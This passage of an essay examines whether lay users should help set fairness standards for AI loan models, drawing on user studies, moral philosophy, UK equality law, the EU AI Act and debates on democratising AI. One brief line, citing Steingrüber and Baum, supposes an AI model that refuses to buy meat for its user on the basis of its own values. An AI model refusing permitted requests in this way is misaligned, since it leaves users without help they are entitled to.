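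Confidence was also an unreliable guide to understanding. It had a correlation of 0.39 with the test score in the first survey but no relationship with it in the second. People who understood a rule also tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, while those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. This link was much weaker in the second survey, but it is a reason to check that lay people know what a metric requires before treating their approval as an endorsement.

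Participants in the longer sessions run by Luo and colleagues scored much better. A researcher used a set of cards to explain eight metrics to them, and they then averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question quiz. This quiz was easier than FairAware's because every question was multiple choice, and without a quiz at the start, we can't tell how much participants learned. Still, the evidence better supports the claim that most lay people misunderstand metrics after a short explanation than the claim that they can't learn them.

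### Judging without a metric

How much this ignorance matters depends on what the person has to judge. People need technical competence to calculate a metric, to tell whether a gap could be due to chance, or to foresee what else will change when someone adjusts the model. To say which inequality matters and why, they need what might be called normative competence. The woman whose car loan the bank refused can argue, without using statistics, that a lender should treat her like a man with almost the same file. Knowing how to calculate the bank's disparate impact ratio may not help an analyst judge whether owning a home should count in an applicant's favour.

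Participants in the online loan study by Nakao and colleagues saw no metrics, yet their verdicts reflected the model's bias against foreigners. On average, 24.3% of verdicts on a foreigner's application were "unfair", compared with 15.9% for a citizen's. Many participants nevertheless reported finding no systematic errors, and the pattern emerged only when the researchers added up everyone's verdicts.

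Participants did much worse at repairing the model. Half of those who suggested new weights would have widened the gap between foreigners and citizens. The claim that judging fairness requires technical knowledge is too broad, because people can recognise a suspect decision without it. But they need that knowledge, or help from someone who has it, to confirm a pattern across thousands of decisions and to correct the model.

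### What lay people choose when they set the standard

Recognising an unfair decision is still easier than choosing the fairness standard for a whole model. In *I think this is fair*, researchers asked lay people to choose that standard. Participants looked at a model that rated 200 people's credit as good or bad, then chose and ranked the attributes on which it should treat people fairly. They then picked a metric for each attribute, or described their own, and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. Finally, they could change their ranking.

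The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The researchers excluded the other four because these participants wanted to judge the model by whether it used the right information to assess who could repay. Excluding them is a reasonable way to keep the data comparable, but it removes a view of fairness that many participants in earlier loan studies held.

The 26 participants chose six attributes each on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most common choices, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. Specialists who use this dataset often consider only those three. But 15 participants also chose whether the applicant had a telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. One called the use of telephone data "just nonsense". Another thought the bank should not decide that one person's purpose was better than another's.

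Twenty participants used different metrics for different attributes, and their reasons often matched what the metrics do. For age, one chose counterfactual fairness because "it's a question of treating people the same". For dependants, another chose conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as savings. This participant reasoned that a bank should also look at the salary or savings of someone who supports a large family.

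Participants also set strict limits. For equalised odds on foreign-worker status, they would accept a deviation of 3.2% on average, whereas specialists often allow 10% or 20%. Ten of the 26 participants changed their ranking at the end, mostly by moving a single attribute.

Nobody in this study chose demographic parity for any attribute, and none of the 18 lay people in *EARN Fairness* (2024) ranked it first. Yet *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) concluded from surveys that demographic parity came closest to people's idea of fairness. The results may differ because people had different metrics to choose from. *EARN Fairness* included conditional statistical parity, which seven people ranked first. Someone who cares about equal treatment but also thinks savings should count may choose demographic parity only when no metric on the list allows for both. If so, a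 developer can't establish which metric the public prefers by asking once with a short list.

When Luo and colleagues let 18 people write their own criteria, the participants produced 47:

| Type of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | People with similar characteristics get the same result |
| Several metrics combined | 8 | Changing someone's gender never changes the result, and men and women get good ratings at the same rate |
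| A new measure of results | 6 | The share of people with good credit whom the model wrongly rates as bad |
| A rule about how the model decides | 18 | The model must not use gender, foreign-worker status or telephone |

Some of the rules were elaborate. One participant wanted credit history to affect the rating most, savings to affect it too, and gender and age to have no effect. Another extended the usual protection for applicants under 25 to those over 65. Thirteen of the 18 tried to imagine how the model might treat other people, while five drew on their own disadvantages.

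These participants could state a standard, give a reason for it and apply it to particular attributes, which is a large part of normative competence. This doesn't show that their standards were good, or that most people would do as well. Both studies recruited through university channels, among others, and 29 of the 30 people in *I think this is fair* had a degree. Given what Saha and colleagues found about education, a more typical group might well have struggled.

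### Whether anyone is an expert on fairness

If choosing a standard is partly a moral question, critics could reply that lay people should defer to people who are better at moral questions. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates, but they disagree about whether they are better at these questions than lay people.

In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), the philosopher David Archard doubts that moral philosophers are moral experts, because modern moral philosophers treat even a developed theory as ultimately based on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. He allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise in fully developing a set of moral judgements, but argues that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want other people to defer to them.

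In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, Gordon (2014) rejects Archard's main argument. The argument does have a weak point, because people can start from what everyone accepts and still reach conclusions that few would reach unaided, as they do in geometry. A philosopher who works out what "treat similar people similarly" implies for lending might know something that a loan applicant who accepts the same principle does not.

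*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, an international survey of philosophers, found that the vast majority agree with Gordon that moral expertise exists and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They widely agree that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but are more divided on whether philosophers are better at judging them. This is weak evidence because philosophers are assessing their own training, and it is especially weak about judgement, where they disagree.

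Experiments give some reason to doubt that training protects moral judgment from bias. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers moral puzzles and varied the wording and order. These changes swayed the philosophers no less than they swayed academics from other fields, and making people pause to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. Later studies have confirmed the effect of order on moral philosophers, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous. So the lay people whose views on loan data changed with the format of a chart showed a weakness that philosophical training doesn't seem to remove. This doesn't prove that philosophers have no expertise, just as a doctor can be swayed by how the odds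 of a treatment are worded and still know more medicine than the patient.

Another problem is that moral experts are especially hard to identify, even if moral expertise is in principle no more suspect than any other kind. The hosts of the podcast Biounethical attribute this view to Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton. In lending, for example, a bank can check a credit analyst's forecasts by waiting to see who repays. But if two analysts disagree about whether to equalise approval rates or error rates, no later event will show which of them chose the fairer metric.

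Philosophers also disagree about whether a lay person who finds a moral expert should defer to that expert. Many think there is something wrong with adopting a moral view on another person's word without understanding the reasons for it. Others see no good objection to taking advice from someone who knows the right answer when you don't. The dispute matters less for numbers. An applicant can take a statistician's word that the ratio is 0.75 and still expect the bank to explain why it finds 0.75 acceptable.

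Even if moral philosophers were experts, that would not help the critics much, because data scientists, not philosophers, usually choose the metrics. *I think this is fair* cites research in which data scientists report persistent difficulty with the choice. Sometimes they take a metric from their organisation's standard set or reuse one from an earlier evaluation. These habits may be sensible for a busy team, but they don't show superior moral judgement.

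### Choosing a metric without knowing what it does

A better reply from critics is that technical and normative competence can't be cleanly separated. A person has to know what a metric does to choose one well, and some participants who gave thoughtful reasons were wrong about what the metrics did.

One participant in *I think this is fair* wanted both consistency and counterfactual fairness, and suspected that "if we do one of these things another metric will also come true", but neither metric guarantees the other. A loan model that ignores gender and approves everyone who earns more than £20,000 never changes its decision when an applicant's gender is changed. But it approves someone earning £20,100 and rejects a nearly identical person earning £19,900, which lowers its consistency. Conversely, a model that approved every man and rejected every woman would be perfectly consistent if everyone's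 closest matches in the data were of the same gender.

A participant in Luo and colleagues' study asked about gender and foreign-worker status, "Wouldn't it just be fair to just not collect it at all?" The participant recognized that the data might be useful for statistics. Without it, the bank couldn't directly calculate its disparate impact ratio for women or foreigners, and it would find a gap caused by income or length of employment much harder to detect.

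The strict limits may have a similar problem. If only 20 of the 200 people in the test data belonged to a group, one changed decision would move that group's approval rate by five percentage points. A limit of 3.2% would then be finer than the data could measure.

The combined criterion in the table above has a drawback that its author may not have foreseen. It requires that gender never affect a rating and that men and women get good ratings at the same rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women have high incomes, and that a model uses only income. The gap between men and women is then 0.15 times the gap between high and low earners, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of home ownership and age. It disappears only if the model rates high and low earners alike, which means ignoring income too. A model that uses more attributes can close the gap in other ways, but these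 may also require it to give less weight to information that predicts repayment.

The reply is correct that a person can't choose a metric responsibly without knowing its consequences, but she doesn't have to derive them herself. A specialist could tell the person who proposed the combined criterion that, in this simple case, equal ratings for men and women would mean ignoring income. She could then give up one half of the criterion, settle for a smaller gap in ratings, or accept that income is ignored. Choosing among these options requires a view about fairness rather than algebra. *I think this is fair* suggests plotting such trade-offs on a graph, so that people can see how much improving one metric would worsen another.

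Specialists also depend on moral judgements. To calculate consistency, an engineer first has to decide what makes two applicants similar, including whether their postcodes should count, and lay people have strong views about that. The average odds difference gives equal weight to gaps between groups in approving people who would repay and gaps in approving people who would default. Someone who thinks refusing a reliable borrower is much worse than approving one who would default should weight them differently. If lay people were disqualified because technical and moral questions are entangled and they lack technical competence, engineers who have no special moral competence would be disqualified too.

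Lay people's lack of technical knowledge is thus a good reason not to feed their slider settings straight into a working model, but a poor one for disregarding their view that owning a telephone shouldn't affect a credit rating. It also makes them dependent on whoever explains the consequences of their choices. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the explanations came from researchers, who weren't selling loans. The researchers also wrote code for criteria that the software couldn't handle, and participants checked that it matched what they meant. A bank's own staff could do the same job, but they would have an interest in which drawbacks they mentioned.

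## The objection that fairness is a right and not a matter of opinion

Some critics would object to letting users set the standard of fairness even if users understood the metrics perfectly. A bank's customers, for example, could agree that foreigners should find it harder to borrow, even after the bank had honestly explained every drawback. These critics argue that protection from discrimination is a right, and that rights should hold universally and consistently. People's verdicts in the experiments varied with their politics, their own results and even the format of a chart.

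The argument draws a conclusion about fairness from premises about discrimination, which is a narrower subject. People who think a lender shouldn't consider whether an applicant has a telephone are complaining about fairness, but they aren't obviously claiming a human right. Even if the argument shows that the use of nationality and gender isn't a matter of opinion, it may not show the same for telephone ownership.

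### Kirkham and the case law

For this objection, Nakao and colleagues cite Reuben Kirkham's 2020 paper *Using European Human Rights Jurisprudence for Incorporating Values into Design*, which, as its title indicates, is about how designers can use European human rights rulings as a source of values. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?*, cite it as an example of thematic analysis applied to legal material. Researchers more often use that method to sort interviews into recurring themes. Keeping users out of fairness decisions goes further than using rulings as a source of values, and Nakao and colleagues attribute that idea only to what "some might suggest".

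Rights have advantages over a survey as a starting point. SCL's *Human Rights and Technology* points out that countries agreed on the main standards in the 1940s and 1950s, that people can enforce them, and that there is plenty of case law. By contrast, the standards people call "AI ethics" lack clear content, according to *AI Governance by Human Rights Centered Design*.

Case law may also not cover the technology that designers are working on. Kirkham (2023), in *(Legal Design) Research through Litigation*, cites the 2020 paper for the point that courts rule on disputes that particular parties bring, usually about events some time ago, and not on questions about technology still in development. A bank that wants to know whether its new model may legally reward a long history with the bank might find no judgment about anything similar.

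### Preferences that should not count

Philosophers have a separate argument for ignoring some of what people want. It began as a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the best policy produces the most well-being or best satisfies people's preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that dislikes even knowing that a minority lives nearby. If all satisfaction counts, a large enough majority could justify removing the minority.

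The same arithmetic applies to a loan. If a rejected foreigner loses 1,000 units of well-being and each hostile customer gains one unit from the rejection, then 1,001 hostile customers are enough to make the rejection "beneficial". The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are too unrealistic to test a moral theory, because real bigots' preferences aren't strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. But Chang points out that even weak preferences can outweigh that suffering if enough people hold them.

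The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi wanted to disregard preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's wishes out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. The hostile part of someone's personality therefore "has no claim for a hearing", but the rest of the person still does. On this view, a bank should disregard a customer's hostility to foreigners but could still listen when the same customer objects to its use of postcodes.

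Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person gets himself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a white applicant favours a law school that excludes Black students. His preference is personal if he wants to improve his own chances, and external if he despises Black students. Dworkin thought that only personal preferences should count, because otherwise a person's chances would depend on how much others like him, as well as on how much they want the same places or loans. He called this a form of double counting.

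H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's "double counting" argument assumes what it has to prove, and prefers to rely on the content of the preferences. We add up everyone's preferences because we think everyone deserves equal concern, so a preference that denies some people equal concern undermines the reason for counting it. Goodin likewise holds, in *Laundering preferences* (2010, first published in 1986), that some preferences are so perverse that they forfeit any right to our respect. Chang describes Goodin's remedy as an "input filter" that removes certain kinds of preference before anyone adds up the rest.

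Dworkin's filter would work badly on fairness feedback, because almost any judgment about someone else's loan is an external preference. It would discard the views of the British spectators who moved money away from a banker without gaining anything themselves, and keep those of a rejected applicant who only wants the money. A narrower filter, which Chang attributes to C. Edwin Baker, excludes only preferences that deny people's equal worth. It would remove "foreigners don't deserve our loans" and keep "telephones shouldn't matter".

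A defender of feedback might answer that a user who calls a decision "unfair" is claiming that it was wrong, not expressing a preference. If so, the bank should treat her verdict as evidence and examine her reasons, and it can dismiss false ones, such as the claim that foreigners deserve less. But this, like the filters, requires knowing her reasons, which an "unfair" button doesn't record.

Dworkin saw the same difficulty in elections, since a vote can mix self-interest with contempt and nobody can separate the two. He proposed letting people vote as they like and giving everyone certain rights that a majority can't override. A bank could similarly accept all feedback and restrict what the retrained model may do.

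### When most users want nationality to count

Nothing in the study by Nakao and colleagues suggests that most participants wanted to penalise foreigners. But the researchers warn that feedback might change if the bank had only a fixed sum to lend. Users might then consider who "deserves" a loan, and perhaps take sensitive attributes into account.

Suppose 70 of 100 users want foreign nationality to carry a weight of −1 and the other 30 want it to carry no weight, so the average is −0.7. Without that weight, a foreign applicant whose file scores 0.5 has a 62% probability of acceptance under the logistic formula. Adding it lowers the score to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, so the model now rejects this applicant but still accepts a citizen with the same file.

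In Britain this would almost certainly be unlawful. The Equality Act 2010 applies to services, including lending, and its definition of race includes nationality. Treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute is direct discrimination. As Binns and Kirkham explain, an organisation normally can't justify direct discrimination, and good intentions are no defence. By the same reasoning, the support of a 70% majority wouldn't be a defence either. The bank also couldn't avoid the problem by writing the rule into its loan agreements, because the Act overrides such terms.

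The 70 users might then ask for years with the bank to count for more. That rule would apply to everyone but would probably hurt foreigners, who are more often newcomers. It would be indirect discrimination if it put foreigners, including the person complaining, at a particular disadvantage and the bank couldn't show that it was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Avoiding defaults is plausibly such an aim, but the bank would need evidence that years with the bank predict repayment. It would struggle to justify the rule if a less harmful measure predicted repayment equally well. Pleasing existing customers would be a much weaker justification.

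| What most users want | Likely position under the Equality Act |
|---|---|
| Foreign nationality lowers the score | Direct discrimination, which the bank can't justify |
| Foreign nationality raises the score, to close a gap | Also direct discrimination, apart from limited room for positive action |
| Years with the bank count for more | Indirect discrimination if it disadvantages foreigners, unless proportionate |
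| Being young lowers the score | Direct discrimination, but the bank can sometimes justify it, because age is an exception |
| Having a telephone no longer matters | Normally the bank's choice |

The second row counts against equating the right with a fairness metric. A bonus for foreigners would raise their disparate impact ratio, but it would treat citizens less favourably because of their nationality. A better ratio therefore doesn't show that feedback has made a model lawful. In the study by Taka and colleagues, the ratio for age fell after users gave feedback, but that doesn't show that those users violated anyone's rights.

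### From a right to a requirement

Anti-discrimination law rules out the hostile users' first request without needing a metric, but it doesn't supply a formula for the rest. Binns and Kirkham note that claimants can use statistics to show indirect discrimination but don't have to. They also cite a 2017 ruling against the Home Office in which the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that a rule disadvantages a group but needn't explain why. This helps people challenge a model that nobody can fully explain. But it gives engineers no figure for an acceptable gap, and the American 0.8 threshold is not part of the British test.

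The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some latitude in deciding how to apply a right. EachOther's *Proportionality, the Margin of Appreciation and our Human Rights* traces this "margin of appreciation" to Handyside v UK. According to *Judging Bioethics and Human Rights*, such deference can irritate purists, while others consider it a proper way to apply universal values in local contexts. A right can therefore be universal without having the same consequences everywhere. This latitude belongs to states, however, so a bank's customers can't claim it.

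Human rights treaties also primarily bind states, so a rejected borrower usually relies on ordinary legislation such as the Equality Act. However, in *Rights as Entitlement vs Rights as Value*, the British judge Lord Sales (2026) quotes a German ruling that the constitution's basic rights express a system of values that must also guide the law between private parties.

Somebody has to turn these general values into instructions an engineer can follow. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, propose doing this with the people affected. They start with a value, work out what it means in a particular setting, and then write technical or organisational requirements. Privacy, for example, might mean informed consent, which might require that the system collect nothing until a person opts in.

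For the loan model, the value is equality. One interpretation is that nationality must not affect a decision, either directly or through a stand-in such as years with the bank. Two requirements might follow: applications that differ only in nationality must get the same result, and the model may reward a long history with the bank only as far as it predicts repayment. These steps are not logical deductions, so two people can share the value and disagree about the interpretation. Aizenberg and van den Hoven therefore want the reasoning written down where everyone can argue with it. A recent immigrant, for example, might point out that a model that requires five years of domestic records excludes her however well she managed her money abroad.

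Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat rights as moral values rather than settled law, so this process can produce requirements stricter than a court would impose. It can also end in a decision not to use AI for the task. But their plan is untested, and they don't say who chooses the participants or how to tell whether the participants agree. If the bank invited only its oldest customers, it could consult them sincerely and never hear about the five years of records.

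### A minimum that feedback may not lower

The objection and the reply are compatible if rights set a minimum and users have a say above it. The bank would retrain its model on feedback, discard any version that falls below the minimum, and let users' views influence which of the remaining versions it chooses. It would need to discard the failing versions first, because if it only gave the minimum a large weight alongside users' votes, enough votes could still outweigh it, as those of the 1,001 hostile customers did.

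The minimum is a fixed standard, not the current model's score. If the bank could lawfully operate with a ratio of 0.90, feedback that lowered the ratio from 0.95 to 0.90 would be permissible. Feedback might also improve a plainly discriminatory model and still leave it discriminatory.

The legal minimum will sometimes overrule a principle that many decent people hold. In the second study by Taka and colleagues, the most popular principle was to treat people the same whether or not the law protects them. Yet British law requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can mean treating them differently, so a bank that follows that principle could break the law even if its users aren't prejudiced. Binns and Kirkham note that data protection law may also restrict the use of a person's disability status in an automated decision when equality law in practice requires it.

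This arrangement works well when people agree on what the minimum requires, but they often don't. Liberals and conservatives who disagree about hiring algorithms that favour marginalised groups could each describe their position as equal treatment. If the bank puts one side's view into the minimum, it settles the main dispute before asking anybody, and users can discuss only minor matters such as telephones.

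The law can give the bank a minimum standard, but that standard depends on the place and the date. A US federal rule removed disparate impact from equal-lending regulation in July 2026, while Britain still prohibits indirect discrimination. EU law restricts nationality discrimination only in some areas. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 20, 2026, bars lenders from discriminating by nationality against people legally resident in the EU, but permits different conditions if objective criteria justify them. It covers a foreign resident's car loan but not a loan for her business. Someone who believes in a universal right can reply that the law has failed to recognise it fully, but then needs some other way to establish what the right requires.

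Courts make mistakes about technology too. Kirkham, a computer scientist, spent seven years bringing freedom of information cases before British tribunals. By his account, one senior judge said that fairly simple procedures in Microsoft Excel required an academic computer scientist's competence, then tried to stop him getting a transcript of the hearing. Kirkham appealed and won a ruling that confirmed litigants' right to transcripts. This is one party's version of cases that weren't about discrimination, but in them an ordinary litigant changed what the law required.

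Equality law also depends heavily on people who complain. Binns and Kirkham regard this as a weakness, because individuals have to go to court and risk the costs. An "unfair" button could reduce this problem. One rejected foreigner can't show a pattern, but a bank that receives thirty similar complaints has good reason to test its model. If the bank ignored the complaints on the ground that fairness is a right and not a matter of opinion, it would make the right harder to enforce.

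### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27 and postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

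Once the duties apply, Article 10 will require developers to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but it doesn't specify a fairness metric. Article 15 will require developers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. That could matter for a model retrained on users' reactions to its own decisions.

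Articles 14 and 26 require human oversight by someone the bank appoints, who must have the competence, training and authority to disregard the model's output. The woman who was refused a car loan has no such authority, but Article 86 gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain significant decisions. Article 27 requires banks that use AI for credit scoring to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand, and the Act's preamble suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups in such assessments. A bank could meet all these duties without retraining its model on applicants' judgments of fairness.

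## The argument that expert monopoly leaves affected people without control

A bank could meet every duty in the AI Act and still choose its fairness metric, its data and its largest acceptable gap without consulting any borrowers. Supporters of user feedback object to this even when the bank chooses well. Nakao and colleagues complain that end-users have lost any control over how AI affects them. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "Right to AI", under which individuals and communities would take a meaningful part in developing and governing the systems that shape their lives.

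The argument has four premises:

1. If other people hold significant power over someone, that person should have some control over how they use it.
2. Designing an AI system that decides about people is a power of this kind.
3. Experts now exercise it almost alone.
4. Asking users whether decisions are fair, and acting on their answers, would give them some control.

Someone can accept the first three and still doubt that pressing "unfair" gives the woman who was refused a car loan control over anything.

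### Freedom and knowledge

The argument rests partly on freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, whether or not they do so. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, illustrate this with a benevolent dictator, who treats his subjects well but gives them no guarantee that he will continue. They see a milder version in AI companies that invite people to help with design, because a company can withdraw the invitation or ignore the answers whenever it likes. On this view, a bank with a perfectly fair model still dominates its applicants if only its goodwill keeps the model fair.

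*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's distinction between domination and oppression. In Young's account, institutions dominate people when they prevent them from helping to decide their own actions or the conditions they act under. Institutions oppress people when they stop them from developing their abilities, or from describing their experience where others will listen. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that an algorithm ordered by an elected government would not dominate the citizens that government represents, but could still oppress a minority whose views nobody had heard.

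The other ground is knowledge. Standpoint theory holds that people's social position affects what they can know, and that those at the bottom of a hierarchy can come to understand things about it that those at the top miss. Its defenders usually add that this understanding takes reflection, often with others in the same position. *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), by the philosopher Miranda Fricker, describes two ways such knowledge gets lost. Listeners may give someone too little credibility because of prejudice, or a society may lack the concepts to make sense of an experience, as when women suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it. Similarly, a bank's form might have no field for ten years of well-managed credit in another country, so the model treats a careful borrower as one with no history.

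These grounds call for different remedies. If the bank lacks knowledge, it can interview a hundred recent immigrants, learn about their foreign records and correct the model without giving any of them a vote. Interviews are not enough to end domination, because the bank can still ignore the next hundred immigrants. A borrower who can tell the bank nothing new still has a claim to control on grounds of freedom.

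Some evidence supports the claim about knowledge. In Gemalmaz and Yin's loan game, players whom the unfair model disfavoured rated it lower in most of the tests, while those it favoured never did. But a rejected applicant usually knows about her own case, and a bank needs to know the pattern across thousands of files to correct a model.

### Leaving for another bank

People have no say in much of the power they live under. For example, a supermarket decides what to stock, and customers who dislike its choices shop elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) raise this point in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* against the claim that AI systems coerce their users. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its user only if she can't easily buy it some other way. Experts could therefore avoid coercion without consulting anyone, as long as people can choose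 between several AIs with different values.

Unlike taxpayers, who can't switch to another tax office, rejected borrowers can try another bank, but how much this helps depends on whether the banks' models make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five lenders wrongly rejects 20% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.03% of reliable borrowers (0.2 to the power of 5) are rejected by all five. If all five lenders buy the same model, 20% are, and having five banks to choose from doesn't help them. Real lenders probably fall somewhere in between, since they may use different models but similar records.

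A more fundamental objection is that only results matter. Patients don't expect a vote on how a laboratory analyses their blood. Wielinga and Buijsman cite Sune Holm's view that the legitimacy of an algorithm for medical referrals depends entirely on its accuracy and fairness. They reply that people also have a reason to care how decision-makers treat them. They cite studies of courts and other institutions where people accepted unwelcome results more readily if someone had listened to them.

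They also describe a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and others in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make it seem fairer, but letting people try out changes, discuss them and depart from its recommendation did, even though 80% of the groups kept the original division. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have discovered that there was no better division.

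Such findings show what people perceive as legitimate, which isn't the same as what is legitimate. Most of Lee's groups felt better about an unchanged result, which could tempt a company such as a bank to seek a similar effect by giving people a button that does nothing. But Lee's participants could have changed the result, so the experiment doesn't show that a fake button would work. Even if it did, it would do nothing for people's freedom.

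### Himmelreich's objections

The best-known critic of calls for participation is the philosopher Himmelreich. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he argues against the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. He claims that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing governance, and uses so many resources that it leads to injustices. He also calls it morally myopic, because it creates popular oversights and new moral problems, and thinks it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than ask the public to take part in more decisions.

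His point about legitimacy is also the most serious objection to treating AI design as a power in its own right. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise it, the heavy burdens of participation may be justified where there is coercion, pervasive impact or involvement in a cooperative system, but AI adds none of these. For example, courts already coerced people and banks already refused loans before they used AI.

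Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that a single application may create no new coercion, but argue that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI as a whole. This stretches the word "coercion", as they admit, and electricity is just as hard to avoid. Their reply may also help Himmelreich, because if the coercion comes from AI as a whole rather than any one system, society-wide legislation looks like a better remedy than consulting users about each bank's model.

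Wielinga and Buijsman have a stronger reply. Social media networks and search engines could not have their present influence without their algorithms, so that influence can't belong only to an older institution. They also discuss Dutch fraud-detection systems and an Austrian system that profiles job seekers. According to a Dutch study they cite, municipal civil servants often develop algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians.

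A loan model is a harder case because the bank had the power to refuse loans before it had the model. But the designer's role is still significant, because the designer decides how the bank uses that power. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, choosing one metric over another changed the number of women with loans from 45 to 60. The designer's choice also affects more people than a branch manager's prejudice would, because it applies to every applicant rather than only those at one branch.

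#### Existing institutions

The redundancy objection is that people in a democracy already control AI through parliaments, regulators and courts. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave important choices open. A law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark, for example, would not mean that voters had approved of replacing translators with AI. The AI Act likewise leaves the choice of fairness metric to others. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that, in principle, no further process is necessary where a democratically legitimate law specifically permits or forbids something.

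But a legislature may leave a choice open on purpose. Parliaments don't set the price of a car loan, and few people think borrowers should therefore vote on it. A gap in the law calls for participation only if the choice left open affects people as seriously as the choices voters normally control. That is plausible for the use of nationality in a credit model, but much less so for the layout of the application form.

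#### Cost

Participation takes time and money, and marginalised people have the least of both. Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, answer that a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for fast, large-scale public input. They helped organise the People's Panel on AI, in which 11 randomly selected members of the British public studied AI governance alongside the 2023 AI Safety Summit and proposed actions for government, industry and universities. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic processes cost companies much less than a loss of public trust or a forced break-up under competition law.

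Paying participants can be cheap. Luo and colleagues spent about 95 minutes with each of 18 people, which would cost less than £260 at the £9 an hour that Verheyden and colleagues paid. Staff time and delays would cost far more. But payment doesn't fully answer Himmelreich's objection, because a single parent with two jobs may not have 95 minutes to spare. If she stays away and a retired homeowner comes, the process may give more influence to people who already had more.

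#### Moral blind spots and the wrong remedy

In the first loan study by Taka and colleagues, participants' changes on average made gender count for less but age and marital status count for more. This may be an example of the public neglecting some kinds of discrimination because it worries mainly about another. Experts can make the same mistake, since those who audit credit data for only three attributes may never ask about the rest.

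The results also give some support to the objection that participation is the wrong remedy. In Taka's second study, users' feedback made the model's treatment of age groups much less equal by one measure. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process which effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to reduce injustice. Taka's participants were not chosen to represent anyone and could not discuss the problem. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination, and base their argument mainly on how people ought to be treated.

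In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin argues that algorithmic injustice includes unjustified hierarchies of power as well as biased outputs, such as those of an algorithm widely used in American hospitals that gave Black patients fewer resources. In Lin's view, it is part of the injustice if a few privileged people make all the decisions about such systems, so sharing those decisions directly reduces it. But Lin warns that some measures called "democratising" could preserve the hierarchy.

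In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They allow that democratisation may have real drawbacks, and refuting these arguments would not establish that a particular form of participation works.

In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers two common objections. The first is that democracies decide slowly and badly. She replies that control by corporate boards and technical elites is worse, and that the remedy is to repair democratic institutions. The second is that a few firms have already captured AI, and she replies that this fatalism is self-fulfilling. In her first reply, she assumes a choice between democracy and corporate boards, so it doesn't answer Himmelreich, who wants public authorities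 to govern AI more democratically.

### Who holds the power now

The phrase "expert monopoly" is only partly accurate. Rejected applicants have no part in designing credit models, but the data scientists who design them don't decide freely either. They work for managers, who answer to owners, and anti-discrimination law restricts them all. Maas and Moreno Inglés think that discussions of participation pay too little attention to ownership. They cite a report that deals involving Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023.

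If data scientists held the power, giving users a say would dilute it, but if the owners hold it, they can overrule users as easily as they overrule data scientists. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want to explore cooperatives and other forms of shared ownership, although they offer no detailed plan.

The obstacles also vary with the size of the system. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls the democratisation of large language models illusory, because designing and producing them takes so much data, labour, energy and organisation that only powerful bodies can do it. It says that small, specialised systems might be different. A credit union could plausibly let its members decide how its loan model works, but a chatbot company with customers in every country would find it far harder to give its users the same control.

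### Who counts as affected

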